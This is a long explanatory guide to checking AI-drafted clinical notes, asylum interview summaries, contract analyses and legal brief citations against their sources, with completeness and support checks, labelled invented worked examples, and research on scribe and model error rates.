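Neither standard is the correct one, but the lenient instruction is closer to the question a doctor faces before signing. The two clinicians who checked the findings also seem to have favored the lenient standard. Fox and colleagues had included among the findings 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real. That is a small sample, and people asked to check a list of suspected errors may be inclined to agree with it. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed something in about 85%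 of the notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. Some of those edits were surely stylistic, but the figure fits the expectation that most notes need at least a small correction.

The standard also helps explain why studies disagree about omissions. In three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their own. Their AI reviewers confirmed 24.6% of the suspected inventions but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. If they had confirmed both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing fact was not important enough to include.

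Some of the variation reflects real differences between products. In one of the earlier audits, the same reviewers found that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. But when Fox and colleagues counted the share of notes with at least one omission, as the Davis physicians had done, they got 15.4%, close to the 18% at Davis. The low figure of 23.1% is therefore no reason to worry less about omissions.

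Vendors also have to choose a standard when they publish error rates. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's research team whose error rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% on the same notes when it counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Before relying on such a rate, a buyer needs to know whether it is a percentage of notes or of sentences, and what the reviewers chose not to count as errors.

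### Notes written by people

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, by some counts many. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of practice consultations. Researchers often use these notes as model answers. All 98 differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the American one. Just over half of the discrepancies in the UK notes were missing facts. Others turned a guess into a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

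Those averages don't show that doctors are far less accurate than scribes, because they were not measured in the same way as the 1.09 findings per AI note. The audit of the clinicians' notes looked for any material difference from the transcript, and no panel tried to reject each reported difference. Fox and colleagues did not apply their method for the scribes to clinicians' notes, so their work can't show which kind of note has more errors.

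Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, judged AI and physicians' notes by the same standard. Reviewers who did not know who had written each note marked invented details in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, based on 97 recorded visits. All of the researchers worked at Suki, which makes the AI scribe. The physicians wrote their notes from the recordings, so they lacked a treating doctor's memory of the visit. Despite the extra inventions, the reviewers preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%, perhaps because they found the AI notes more thorough.

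The 20% may include things that a doctor would not call inventions. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that raters penalised doctors for writing down reasoning they had not spoken aloud. One doctor recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight. Another wrote down a specific liver test after saying "let's get some blood tests done". Both doctors may have been right, but a recording could not confirm it. An AI scribe that adds the same kind of detail has no unspoken decision of its own to report.

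Studies that rate overall quality disagree about whether people or AI scribes write better notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a comparison by Ashok Reddy and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They gave recordings of five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing their source. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a visit about back pain with background noise. Epocrates reports that clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 for that visit and the AI scribes averaged 20.3.

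Foo and colleagues found the opposite tendency in four simulated Australian consultations. Four AI scribes averaged between 40 and 45 points out of 50 and the doctors' notes averaged 38, although the difference was not statistically significant. The two studies' results may differ partly because the Australian doctors had to type while talking to the patient, as many do in practice, whereas the clinicians in the American study only had to listen to a recording and write. The scores are also very subjective. One Australian rater gave the doctors' notes an average of 27 points, and another gave the same notes 46.

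Neither set of scores can be converted into a number of errors, because raters also judged qualities such as organisation and brevity. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) made a more practical comparison by asking reviewers at a Dutch hospital whether they would trust each document in routine care. For each of 292 hospital stays, two reviewers read an unedited AI summary and one by the patient's physicians, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers said they would trust the physicians' summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. They rated the two about equally correct, but the AI summaries less complete.

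## How to check a clinical note against the consultation and the record

Doctors are usually told only to review an AI draft before signing it. Kuhn's *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) calls this advice appropriate but incomplete, because it does not tell the doctor where a note is likely to have lost or changed something. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires a check every time, within a period that allows "a meaningful review", but leaves the method to the clinician.

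A check that looks for both omissions and false statements has five steps:

1. Choose the source.
2. Before opening the draft, list the facts that must be in it.
3. Look for each of those facts in the draft (the completeness check).
4. Take each statement in the draft back to the source (the support check).
5. Correct the draft and sign it.

The checker has to write the list before reading the draft because a draft draws attention to whatever it covers, as the incomplete fault diagram did for people diagnosing a car. Researchers have used both checks to count errors in notes, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence with working doctors, so its detection rate is unknown.

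### Choosing the source

The doctor can check a consultation note against memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's record. Memory is the quickest source to use, but it fades. It is often the only source for things nobody said aloud. Kuhn's examples include a finding the clinician saw but did not mention, a gesture, and the clinician's unspoken reasoning.

A transcript is easy to search and contains details the doctor has forgotten. However, software wrote it, so it can contain the same error as the note. For example, if the software confuses the speakers, it can turn a doctor's question into a patient's statement, and the transcript will then seem to support a symptom the patient never reported. The recording can settle such doubts, but listening to all of it is slow. A workable compromise is to read the transcript and play the recording only for details where a misheard word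 would matter, such as a drug name, a dose, left or right, or a one-word answer about an allergy.

Some evidence from dictation suggests that correcting machine transcripts helps. O'Kane and colleagues cite a 2018 study of documents that doctors dictated to speech recognition software, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers included professional transcriptionists, and a doctor checking notes between appointments may be less thorough.

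The patient's record is the best source for regular medicines, known allergies and earlier results, but it contains errors too. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared 40 expert-written notes from a public collection with the transcripts. They found unsupported content in 32 notes and omissions in all 40. One note described tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who had come about pain in the right arm. If the record lists a tablet that the patient says she has stopped taking, the doctor should find out which is right rather than assume the record is.

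### When the recording is gone

Under NHS England's guidance, an organisation may delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. In the suggested wording for patients, the clinician promises deletion "once I have checked that the notes are accurate". If a clinician signs off without checking, the recording and transcript may therefore be unavailable for a later check.

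Vendors and hospitals keep these files for very different periods. CarePilot either does not store audio persistently or deletes it within 24 hours. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives a 90-day limit for both. Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* lets each site set its own limit, and the system deletes nothing if the site sets none.

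Clinicians cannot always open a stored file. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives the same 90-day limit, but nurses cannot play back the audio and can read the transcript only during their current shift. The highlighting that links values to their source disappears once the nurse files the values. Nurses using this product therefore have to check the values before filing them.

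Organisations have reasons to delete recordings and transcripts early. Recordings are sensitive and, according to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, a transcript that differs from the signed note can create legal exposure. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, object that deleting the audio immediately makes it impossible to verify the transcript later. They propose keeping the audio, with restricted access, until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a short fixed period of quality sampling. Either rule would give the signing clinician enough time to check the note, but only the fixed period gives anyone else time to repeat the check.

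Patients who ask for the recording can't always get it. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a trial court in Washington State rejected one such request in August 2026. The judge held that the audio was exempt from the state's law on access to health records because the clinic used it for an administrative purpose. By contrast, NHS England tells organisations that patients' right of access covers recordings and transcripts the organisations still hold, and that they must pause deletion when a request arrives.

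If both the recording and the transcript are gone, the doctor can still compare the draft with what staff entered separately at the time, such as the prescription, test requests and measurements. These entries show what the clinic did but rarely what the patient said. If only the doctor's memory supports an important allergy, dose or symptom, asking the patient again is safest. A statement that nobody can confirm should stay in the note only if the doctor marks it as unconfirmed. Marking a possible allergy this way is better than silently deleting it, which could do more harm.

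This is easier to deal with before buying the software. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests asking suppliers whether users can read and correct the transcript, whether they can still see it after the software has produced the note, and how long each type of data is kept.

### Listing the facts that must be there

A fixed checklist helps the checker remember every category. For most consultations, it should cover allergies, medicines and doses, abnormal findings, warning symptoms the patient reported or denied, and follow-up, including who is responsible for it. O'Kane and colleagues' checklist for dentists adds the side of the body, the diagnosis, consent, units of measurement and safety-netting (advice on when to seek help).

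But a draft can have something under every heading and still leave out the fact that matters. A list made for the particular patient avoids this, though it takes longer and depends on who makes it. The two work well together if the doctor uses the headings as prompts and writes the patient's facts beneath them. "Penicillin: facial swelling" is much more useful than "allergies". For treatments, the list should give the final decision, not every option discussed.

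A doctor who has just seen the patient can write most of the list from memory and then skim the transcript for anything forgotten. Someone who was not there has to read the transcript first. In Gupta and colleagues' study, clinicians judged an average of about 52 facts that software had extracted from each consultation's transcript, but the signer needs to list only those whose omission could change the patient's care. Software could draft this list too, although it might miss the same fact that was left out of the note.

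O'Kane and colleagues recommend restating key details aloud during the consultation to confirm them, which can also make the list easier to write. A doctor who ends with "so, no allergies, and you'll ring us on Friday if the rash spreads" has said most of the list and given the patient a chance to correct it.

### Looking for each fact in the draft

The doctor compares the draft with the list and marks each fact as present, missing or changed. A keyword search can miss errors because the right words can appear with the wrong meaning. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician described sudden weight gain as a reason to make urgent contact, but the note gave it as a reason to book a routine appointment. In another, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded both as denied.

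A fact also needs to be in the right place. An allergy that appears only in the history should not count as present, because a colleague about to prescribe may not look there. In Fox and colleagues' study, 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading were upheld under strict review and 88.5% under lenient review. A doctor about to sign should use the lenient standard, treat misplaced text as an error, and move or repeat the fact where the next reader will look for it.

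### Taking each statement back to the source

Next, the doctor works through the draft and looks for the passage in the source that supports each statement. Checking every statement is the only way to be sure of finding an invented detail that looks harmless, and it is practical for a short note. But the notes that clinicians marked in Gupta and colleagues' study averaged about 47 sentences, which is a lot to trace between appointments.

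A doctor who can't check everything should check the statements that would do the most harm if false. These include statements about medicines, doses, allergies, diagnoses, the side of the body, examination findings, tests recorded as done and advice recorded as given. Checking only what looks odd would miss most invented details, because they look ordinary. An error in an unchecked minor remark, such as one about sleep or family history, may still matter to a later reader.

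A doctor who checks only the assessment and plan can miss errors in the history and examination, where a scribe may have turned a reported symptom into a denied one. Some doctors may prefer to check only the assessment and plan because that part tells the next clinician what to do, but it relies on the history and examination. Fox and colleagues found a note whose vital signs included a temperature of 13.7°C, a garbled version of a reading the patient had taken at home. Anyone who read that line would notice the error, but a doctor who skipped to the plan would not see it.

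A matching phrase in the transcript does not always support the statement in the note. In another of the consultations, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that advice as given during this visit. The vendor Abridge rates statements against the transcript on a scale from directly supported, through reasonable and questionable inferences, to unmentioned and contradicted. An inference is acceptable in the signed note only if the doctor actually made it. The doctor should correct a contradicted statement, and remove an unmentioned one unless the record or the doctor's own knowledge supports it.

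Treatments that the clinician proposes and then withdraws need particular care. A checker who searched the transcript for "thumb" would find the clinician proposing the thumb splint and might stop before the correction. The checker has to read on until the conversation changes subject, then search for any later mention of the treatment. The list also helps, since it should give the treatment as "wrist brace". Some of the notes named a different treatment in the plan, so an attentive reader could have caught the contradiction without the transcript. Two of the three products made this error, but all of Fox and colleagues' examples came from that one consultation, so nobody can say how common it is.

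### Correcting and signing

An error may appear in several places, so after correcting a drug name in the plan, the doctor should look for the wrong name in the history and the medication list. Scribes can also produce patient letters and referrals from the same recording, and correcting the note may not correct those. If the doctor has to copy the text into the record by hand, O'Kane and colleagues advise checking the patient's identity first, because even an accurate note can be pasted into the wrong file.

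NHS England requires clinicians to correct inaccuracies before the information enters the record. It also suggests adding a line saying that an ambient scribe helped write the document and that the responsible professional has reviewed it, which is true only if the professional has already checked the note.

### An invented consultation

The following consultation is invented. A 58-year-old man sees his GP about a cough, and a scribe with no access to his record drafts the note. Before opening the draft, the GP lists ten facts:

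1. He has had a cough with green sputum for three weeks.
2. He coughed up blood twice last week.
3. He has not lost weight.
4. He smokes 20 cigarettes a day.
5. Penicillin gives him a rash.
6. He takes amlodipine 5mg once a day.
7. His temperature is 38.1°C and there are crackles at the base of the right lung.
8. The GP suspects a chest infection and prescribes doxycycline, 200mg today and then 100mg a day for four days.
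9. He will have a chest X-ray this week.
10. The GP will phone him with the result on Friday.

The draft reads:

> Three-week cough with green sputum. No weight loss. Smokes 20 a day. Takes amlodipine 5mg once daily. Penicillin allergy (rash). Temperature 38.1°C, crackles at right lung base, oxygen saturation 97%. Impression: chest infection. Plan: doxycycline 200mg today, then 100mg daily for four days. Chest X-ray this week.

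The note is tidy and has no internal contradictions. The X-ray might make a careful reader wonder whether something is missing, but a three-week cough in a smoker seems to explain it. The table shows what we would expect each method to find.

| Error | Reading alone | Support check | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood in the sputum left out | Probably missed, because the other symptoms fit the diagnosis | Missed, because there is no statement to check | Found |
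| Friday phone call left out | Probably missed, because the X-ray looks like a complete follow-up plan | Missed, because there is no statement to check | Found |
| Oxygen saturation of 97% invented | Probably missed, because a normal reading is plausible | Found, because nobody mentioned a reading | Missed, because it is not on the list |

The GP may do better than this when reading alone, since she was there and might remember the blood. If she checked only the assessment and plan, she might notice the missing phone call, but she would not read the sections containing the other two errors.

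A reviewer using a checklist of headings could also miss both omissions. The draft would satisfy the heading "warning symptoms" because it says the patient has not lost weight, and "follow-up" because it mentions the X-ray. Only a list of the specific facts would show the reviewer that the blood and the phone call are missing.

The support check shows the GP that nobody mentioned an oxygen reading, but it can't show whether she took one without saying so. She remembers that she did not, so she deletes the reading from the note. Even if she had taken one, the scribe could not have known the number, so she would have to enter the real one. Deleting the false reading also raises the useful question of whether a patient with these symptoms should have had his oxygen measured.

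### Discharge summaries and other summaries of a record

A summary of a hospital stay can contain the same kinds of error, but the record may run to hundreds of pages, and nobody can reread all of it before signing. The signer has to make the list from the parts of the record most likely to contain important facts. These include the allergy record, the medicines on admission and at discharge, abnormal and pending results, operation reports and the last few days of progress notes. For each medicine that changed, the signer should list whether the team started it, stopped it or changed the dose, and why. This search can miss an important fact that appears only once in an unexpected place, such as a nurse's note about a fall.

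The record may also lack facts that the summary needs, such as a follow-up plan that nobody has written down yet, so whoever makes the list has to ask the discharging doctor about the plan as well as search the record for it.

The support check is best done against the original entry, such as the laboratory result or the operation report, because hospital staff copy a great deal of text from one note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research that put duplication between successive notes at 54% to 78%. Five notes that agree about a diagnosis may therefore all repeat the same mistake. The signer also has to check later entries, because a decision may have been reversed, as with the withdrawn splint. One clinician may start a drug on Monday and another may stop it on Thursday.

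Some software speeds up the search by showing the source beside the draft. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes a feature that lets clinicians highlight text in a consultation note, see the matching passage in the transcript and play the audio. A similar design for record summaries would open the dated result or progress note that each sentence came from.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a related design with three physicians and 24 reports on patients with chronic diseases. Each section of the draft appeared beside charts of the data it described, and the software was designed to flag missing data. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content, but they still verified everything and reported no significant time savings. They rated the ease of finding information at 5.08 out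 of 10, where 5 stood for their usual practice, so by their own account the charts made little difference. The study can't show whether the display helped physicians catch errors, because none were planted. The sources were mainly medication lists, device readings and short conversations, which amount to much less material than a hospital record.

A link from the draft to the source helps only with the support check. Abridge also lets clinicians search the transcript by keyword, which helps if they already know what to look for. Bedi and colleagues' blue flags work from the source to the draft to mark omissions, though software can miss omissions too. Even for the support check, the link leads to the passage that the software matched to the statement, so the signer may have to scroll past the highlighted text to find a later entry that reversed the decision.

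## How to check a case summary or a contract analysis

A doctor checking a consultation note has usually just seen the patient, but the reader of a case summary may never have met anyone in the case and may be relying on the summary because the file is too long to read. If the summary leaves out a fact, such as the arrest that made an asylum applicant flee, that reader may decide the case as if it had never happened.

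### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Officials in the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decide asylum claims partly from an interview whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots of a tool that summarises these transcripts. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

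Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it, and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. With the remaining summaries, decision-makers reviewed each transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a sample of decisions checked for quality, those made with and without summaries were similar.

These results apply to summaries that a specialist had already screened, and the 23 minutes exclude the specialists' time. The decision-makers logged their own cases, and the Home Office had picked their units because those units were available. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is probably six people, since only 26 answered the survey. The summaries gave no page references because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple, and some users said the lack of references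 was why they saved little time.

All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and specialists now check only a sample of its summaries. When a member of Parliament asked about error rates a week before the rollout, the minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, gave figures from the 2024 pilots. Newer figures have come mainly through the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first review. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed.

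Those 30 are 15% of the sample, still well above the pilot's 9%. If the sample was random, the true rate could be from about 10% to 20%. The specialists may also have applied a different standard from the pilot's. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes their marking form. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot make it fail. The failure rate may therefore understate omissions, although a specialist might well mark a summary as not useful if its central fact is missing.

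The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates the share of summaries checked at 0.3%. The estimate uses the average caseload because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months. Specialists found 45 failures among 203 summaries, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many summaries are faulty.

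The Home Office's main answer is that the summary does not replace the transcript. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces it. This objection goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can probably read the transcript faster, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher.

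But an official can read the whole transcript without comparing the summary with it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing led by an Open Rights Group campaigner, write that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source. They may not have time to, either. In a July 2025 survey of 252 decision-makers by the official inspectorate of borders and immigration, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output over its quality (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of asylum casework*). The survey took place before the rollout, so it shows the pressure on staff but not how they use the summaries. Applicants would be the most likely to notice a missing fact, but they cannot see the summary, although they can correct the record of the interview.

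The inspectorate may look at the tool next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Error rates for other kinds of legal summary are hard to find. In *BriefMe* (2025), an author with legal expertise reviewed 30 AI summaries of arguments from legal briefs and found that some added information that was wrong or not in the original. An automated grader had already given all 30 low scores, so the review cannot show how common such errors are.

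### Missed and invented clauses

Contract analysis is easier to measure because researchers have an answer key. In the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), law students supervised by experienced lawyers marked 41 types of clause in 510 commercial contracts. Researchers check every contract for the same 41 types, much as lawyers look for particular clauses when a client is buying a company.

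In *LegalHalluLens*, the most recent large test on these contracts, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) gave four models the full text of every contract and asked about each type of clause. The models missed 4.5% to 18.0% of the clauses that were present and reported 7.7% to 19.1% of the absent clauses as present. The model that missed the fewest clauses invented the most, and the one that missed the most invented the fewest, so a buyer who looks at only one of these rates could easily choose the wrong tool.

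A lawyer reading an analysis needs to know how often "no such clause" is wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that a typical contract contains about 13 of the 41 types. One of the models, GPT-5.2, missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and invented 11.8% of those that were absent. For a typical contract, that gives

- 13 × 0.116 ≈ 1.5 clauses missed
- 28 × 0.118 ≈ 3.3 clauses invented
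- 28 − 3.3 = 24.7 clauses correctly reported as absent.

The model would therefore answer "no such clause" about 26 times, and 1.5 of those answers, or about one in 17, would be wrong. For the other models, the error rate for these answers ranges from about one in 40 to one in 12. Because most of these answers are right, a lawyer who checks a few and finds no errors may stop too soon.

Even when the models found the right clause, an AI grader judged that just over half of their descriptions contradicted the text the experts had marked, most often because the model got the clause's scope wrong. The grader required every number and exception to match, so a lawyer might forgive some of these errors, but leaving out an exception can matter as much as missing the whole clause.

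*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 of the same contracts. Four commercial models wrongly answered "no related clause" for 1.1% to 7.2% of the clauses that were present. The rate was as high as 30.6% for models that a law firm can run on its own computers, which some firms prefer for confidentiality. One small model never made this mistake but had one of the worst overall scores, presumably because it nearly always returned some text, relevant or not.

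Newer models probably do better. How they compare with lawyers is less clear. Liu and colleagues describe most of the models as comparable to junior legal assistants, but they scored the models against the answer key, not against assistants doing the same work. Yadav and Gurugubelli had no human reviewers either. The students who made the answer key may also have missed clauses, so some of the "invented" clauses may be real.

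### Checking the answers against the document

As with a clinical note, the checker should list what the draft needs to cover before opening it. For a contract, the list depends on what the client wants to do. If the client is buying a company, for example, it should include change-of-control clauses. For a case summary, the list should include the questions that matter to the decision. In an asylum claim, these include whom the applicant fears, what happened and when, whether the authorities could protect her, and whether she could live safely elsewhere in the country.

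The checker then searches the whole document for the answer to each question, even if the analysis already gives a plausible one. The checker searches for related terms as well as the name on the checklist, because a clause on change of control may mention only a merger, a transfer of shares or a new owner. A text search also misses scanned pages that haven't been converted to text, and signed amendments are often scans.

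If a draft says that a contract lacks a particular clause, that statement has to be checked like any other. No single page can confirm it, so the checker has to search for several likely wordings and read in full the parts of the contract where the clause would normally be. A case summary can make a similar claim, such as "the applicant did not report the attack to the police". The interviewer may never have asked about this, in which case the transcript doesn't show whether the applicant reported the attack, and the summary misrepresents the transcript.

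A clause's meaning may depend on other pages of the contract. If a contract limits liability to "the Charges", the definition of Charges might cover all the fees or only the first year's. A cross-reference may lead to an exception, or to a clause that no longer exists. Schedules often contain the terms for one particular service, and an amendment may have replaced the clause. In an asylum file, the applicant's corrections amend the interview record, so an official who checks the summary against the uncorrected transcript may approve an error.

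Recording the page for every answer lets someone else repeat the check and makes it harder to accept an answer from vague memory. For depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial, page and line numbers are better. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that extracts facts from a deposition, gives the page and lines for each, and marks those missing from the summary. In one of the paper's examples, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony supports the amount without specifying life insurance. A checker who searched only for the number would have missed the unsupported detail.

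### An invented contract

The following contract is invented. A client is about to buy a payroll company and asks how much it could owe its largest customer if something goes wrong. The contract with that customer is 40 pages long and calls the payroll company "the Supplier". It includes these two provisions:

> Clause 14.2 (page 11): The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed £500,000.
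>
> Schedule 4, paragraph 9 (page 38): The limit in clause 14.2 does not apply to losses arising from a breach of this Schedule.

Schedule 4 deals with data protection. The AI analysis has one entry on the subject: "Liability cap: £500,000 in total (clause 14.2, page 11)."

The entry is accurate, but the client will conclude that the company can never owe this customer more than £500,000, when in fact there is no limit if the company leaks the customer's payroll records. Yadav and Gurugubelli warn that an invented liability cap creates a false ceiling on risk, and a real cap reported without its exception has the same effect here.

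Searching the whole document, including the schedules, for "14.2", "liability" and "limit" finds the exception. A support check would miss it, because that check leads to page 11, where everything matches. Following cross-references from clause 14.2 would also miss it, because the only reference linking the two is in the schedule.

Whether the checker looks for exceptions to a cap in a contract may depend on the checklist. If the only question on the list is whether there is a cap, the checker can confirm it on page 11 and move on. If the list also includes a question about what falls outside the cap, an analysis that mentions no exceptions implies that there are none, and the checker has to search all 40 pages before accepting that.

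It also matters which part of the contract takes priority if two parts conflict. In this one, clause 1.3 gives priority to the schedules, which removes any doubt that the exception applies. The checker's record might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Where the checker looked |
|---|---|---|
| What is the cap on the Supplier's liability? | £500,000 in total | Clause 14.2, page 11 |
| What falls outside the cap? | Losses from a breach of the data protection schedule | Schedule 4, paragraph 9, page 38; clause 1.3, page 2, on priority |
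| Can the customer cancel if someone buys the Supplier? | No such clause found | Searched for "control", "ownership", "merger", "shares" and "assign"; read clauses 16 and 17, all schedules and the 2025 amendment |

The last row is longer because another lawyer can judge a negative answer only by knowing where the checker looked.

### What a list cannot find

A list of questions covers only what its author thought of. Suppose the payroll contract also obliged the Supplier to keep its Leeds office open until 2030. The usual questions about liability, termination or renewal would not lead a reviewer to that clause, though it might change the price the client is willing to pay. Unusual terms are often what a buyer's lawyers most want to find. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) gives an unexpected change-of-control trigger and a non-standard limit on liability as examples. A list can include both subjects,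 but its author cannot foresee every unusual form they might take.

Language models also seem to be weakest on unusual terms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and had six models pick it from a set of options. The models were right 87% of the time overall, and 93.6% when the clause followed the usual market or legal default. All six failed on the same five contracts, and in each the hidden clause reversed a default. The study tested how well models predict a missing clause, not how well they read one they can see. But a model that fills a gap with its prediction will produce a normal-looking term, and a lawyer who also expects that term is unlikely to question it.

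The only general remedy is for someone to read the source without looking for anything in particular. This is practical for one important contract but not for the hundreds in a large acquisition. If many of them follow a standard form, software can compare each one with the form and show every change, including those nobody thought to list. For the rest, the lawyers can read the most valuable contracts in full and a random sample of the others.

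An asylum interview has no standard form to compare it with. Suppose an applicant who fears arrest for her politics mentions, while describing an ordinary week, that she no longer goes to the mosque. In some countries, that could also put her in danger. A summary organised around her political claim might leave the remark out, and checking it against a list of questions about that claim would not reveal the omission. An official who reads the transcript before the summary can add the remark to the list, but will probably save much less than 23 minutes.

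## How to check the citations, quotations and legal claims in a brief

A brief is a lawyer's written argument to a court, based on the law and the evidence in the case. The law, unlike a contract, is too large to read in full, so the checker has to start with the decisions the draft cites and then look for important ones it leaves out.

### What a citation is for

Lawyers use citations to show judges where to find the authority for a legal claim. In the American citation *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal Co.*, 556 F.3d 177, 201 (4th Cir. 2009), the names of the parties come first. The decision starts on page 177 of volume 556 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and the passage the lawyer relies on is on page 201. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 2009.

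Which court decided a case matters because judges must follow the courts above them, but not courts elsewhere. A judge who sees a citation to a higher court may accept the claim without opening the decision. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina warned that some judges lack the time to verify every citation, and that some clients can't afford to have their lawyers check the other side's. Opposing lawyers sometimes miss errors too. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a brief before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited two non-existent cases, and the government's lawyers answered it without mentioning them.

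A full check asks six questions:

1. Does the decision exist?
2. Do the name, court, date and page match it?
3. Are the quoted words in it?
4. Does it support the sentence that cites it?
5. Is it still good law?
6. What contrary authority is missing?

The first five questions make up the support check and the last is the completeness check. The early questions are quick and need little legal knowledge, so it makes sense to ask them first and confirm that a case exists before studying what it decided.

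### Finding the decision

To answer the first question, the checker looks up the volume and page in a case-law database and opens the result. This takes care but no legal training. A free database may lack a genuine case. In the test set for *Who Checks the Citations?*, 132 correct citations returned nothing on CourtListener, a large free collection of American decisions. A checker who finds nothing there should try a commercial service, such as Westlaw or Lexis, before concluding that the AI invented the case.

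Very occasionally, an invented case turns up in a search. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of this kind, a New York judge attached one of the fake decisions to his 2023 ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both added the fake decision's full text and linked its citations to other fake cases, then removed the text within a few days.

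To answer the second question, the checker has to compare the citation with the decision's first page. The fake case in *Mata* had a volume and page number that belonged to a real case, so a checker who only confirmed that the citation returned a result would have approved it. The checker also has to look at the cited page. In *Fivehouse*, a government lawyer cited pages 295 and 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Free databases often lack the printed page numbers, so this step may require a paid subscription.

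A paralegal can answer both questions. If the check stops there, every false quotation and every false account of a real case will pass.

### Comparing the quotations

To answer the third question, the checker opens the full decision, not a summary, and compares each quotation against it word for word. This takes patience more than legal skill. Searching for a short phrase from the quotation is the quickest way to find the passage, but the checker still has to read the whole sentence and the ones around it.

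The *Fivehouse* brief shows why quotations need to match the source exactly. The lawyer quoted *Ohio Valley* as holding that a court's review "is limited to the administrative record that was before the agency". The decision says that review is "typically limited" to the record that was "available to the agency", and explains why courts often look further in environmental cases. The misquotation left out "typically", which allowed for those exceptions.

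*Reminder*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces another firm's account of an incomplete check. The lead lawyer had looked up the AI's cases and confirmed that they were real and relevant, but nobody compared the quotations with the decisions. Two invented quotations remained through more than eleven rounds of revision.

Quotations from other sources need the same check. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found an invented quotation credited to the official commentary on sentencing. A lawyer in another appeal attributed invented words to the opposing side's brief, which was already in the court's file.

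An exact quotation can mislead if it comes from a dissent or from a passage where the judge describes an argument before rejecting it. Checking the quotations also misses paraphrases, because they have no quotation marks to prompt a comparison with the source.

### Reading the decision for support

The fourth question takes legal training. Someone has to read the decision, work out what the court decided and why, and compare that with the sentence in the brief. It helps to write a one-line summary of the decision before rereading the brief's sentence, because a confident description makes it easy to see in the decision what the brief led one to expect.

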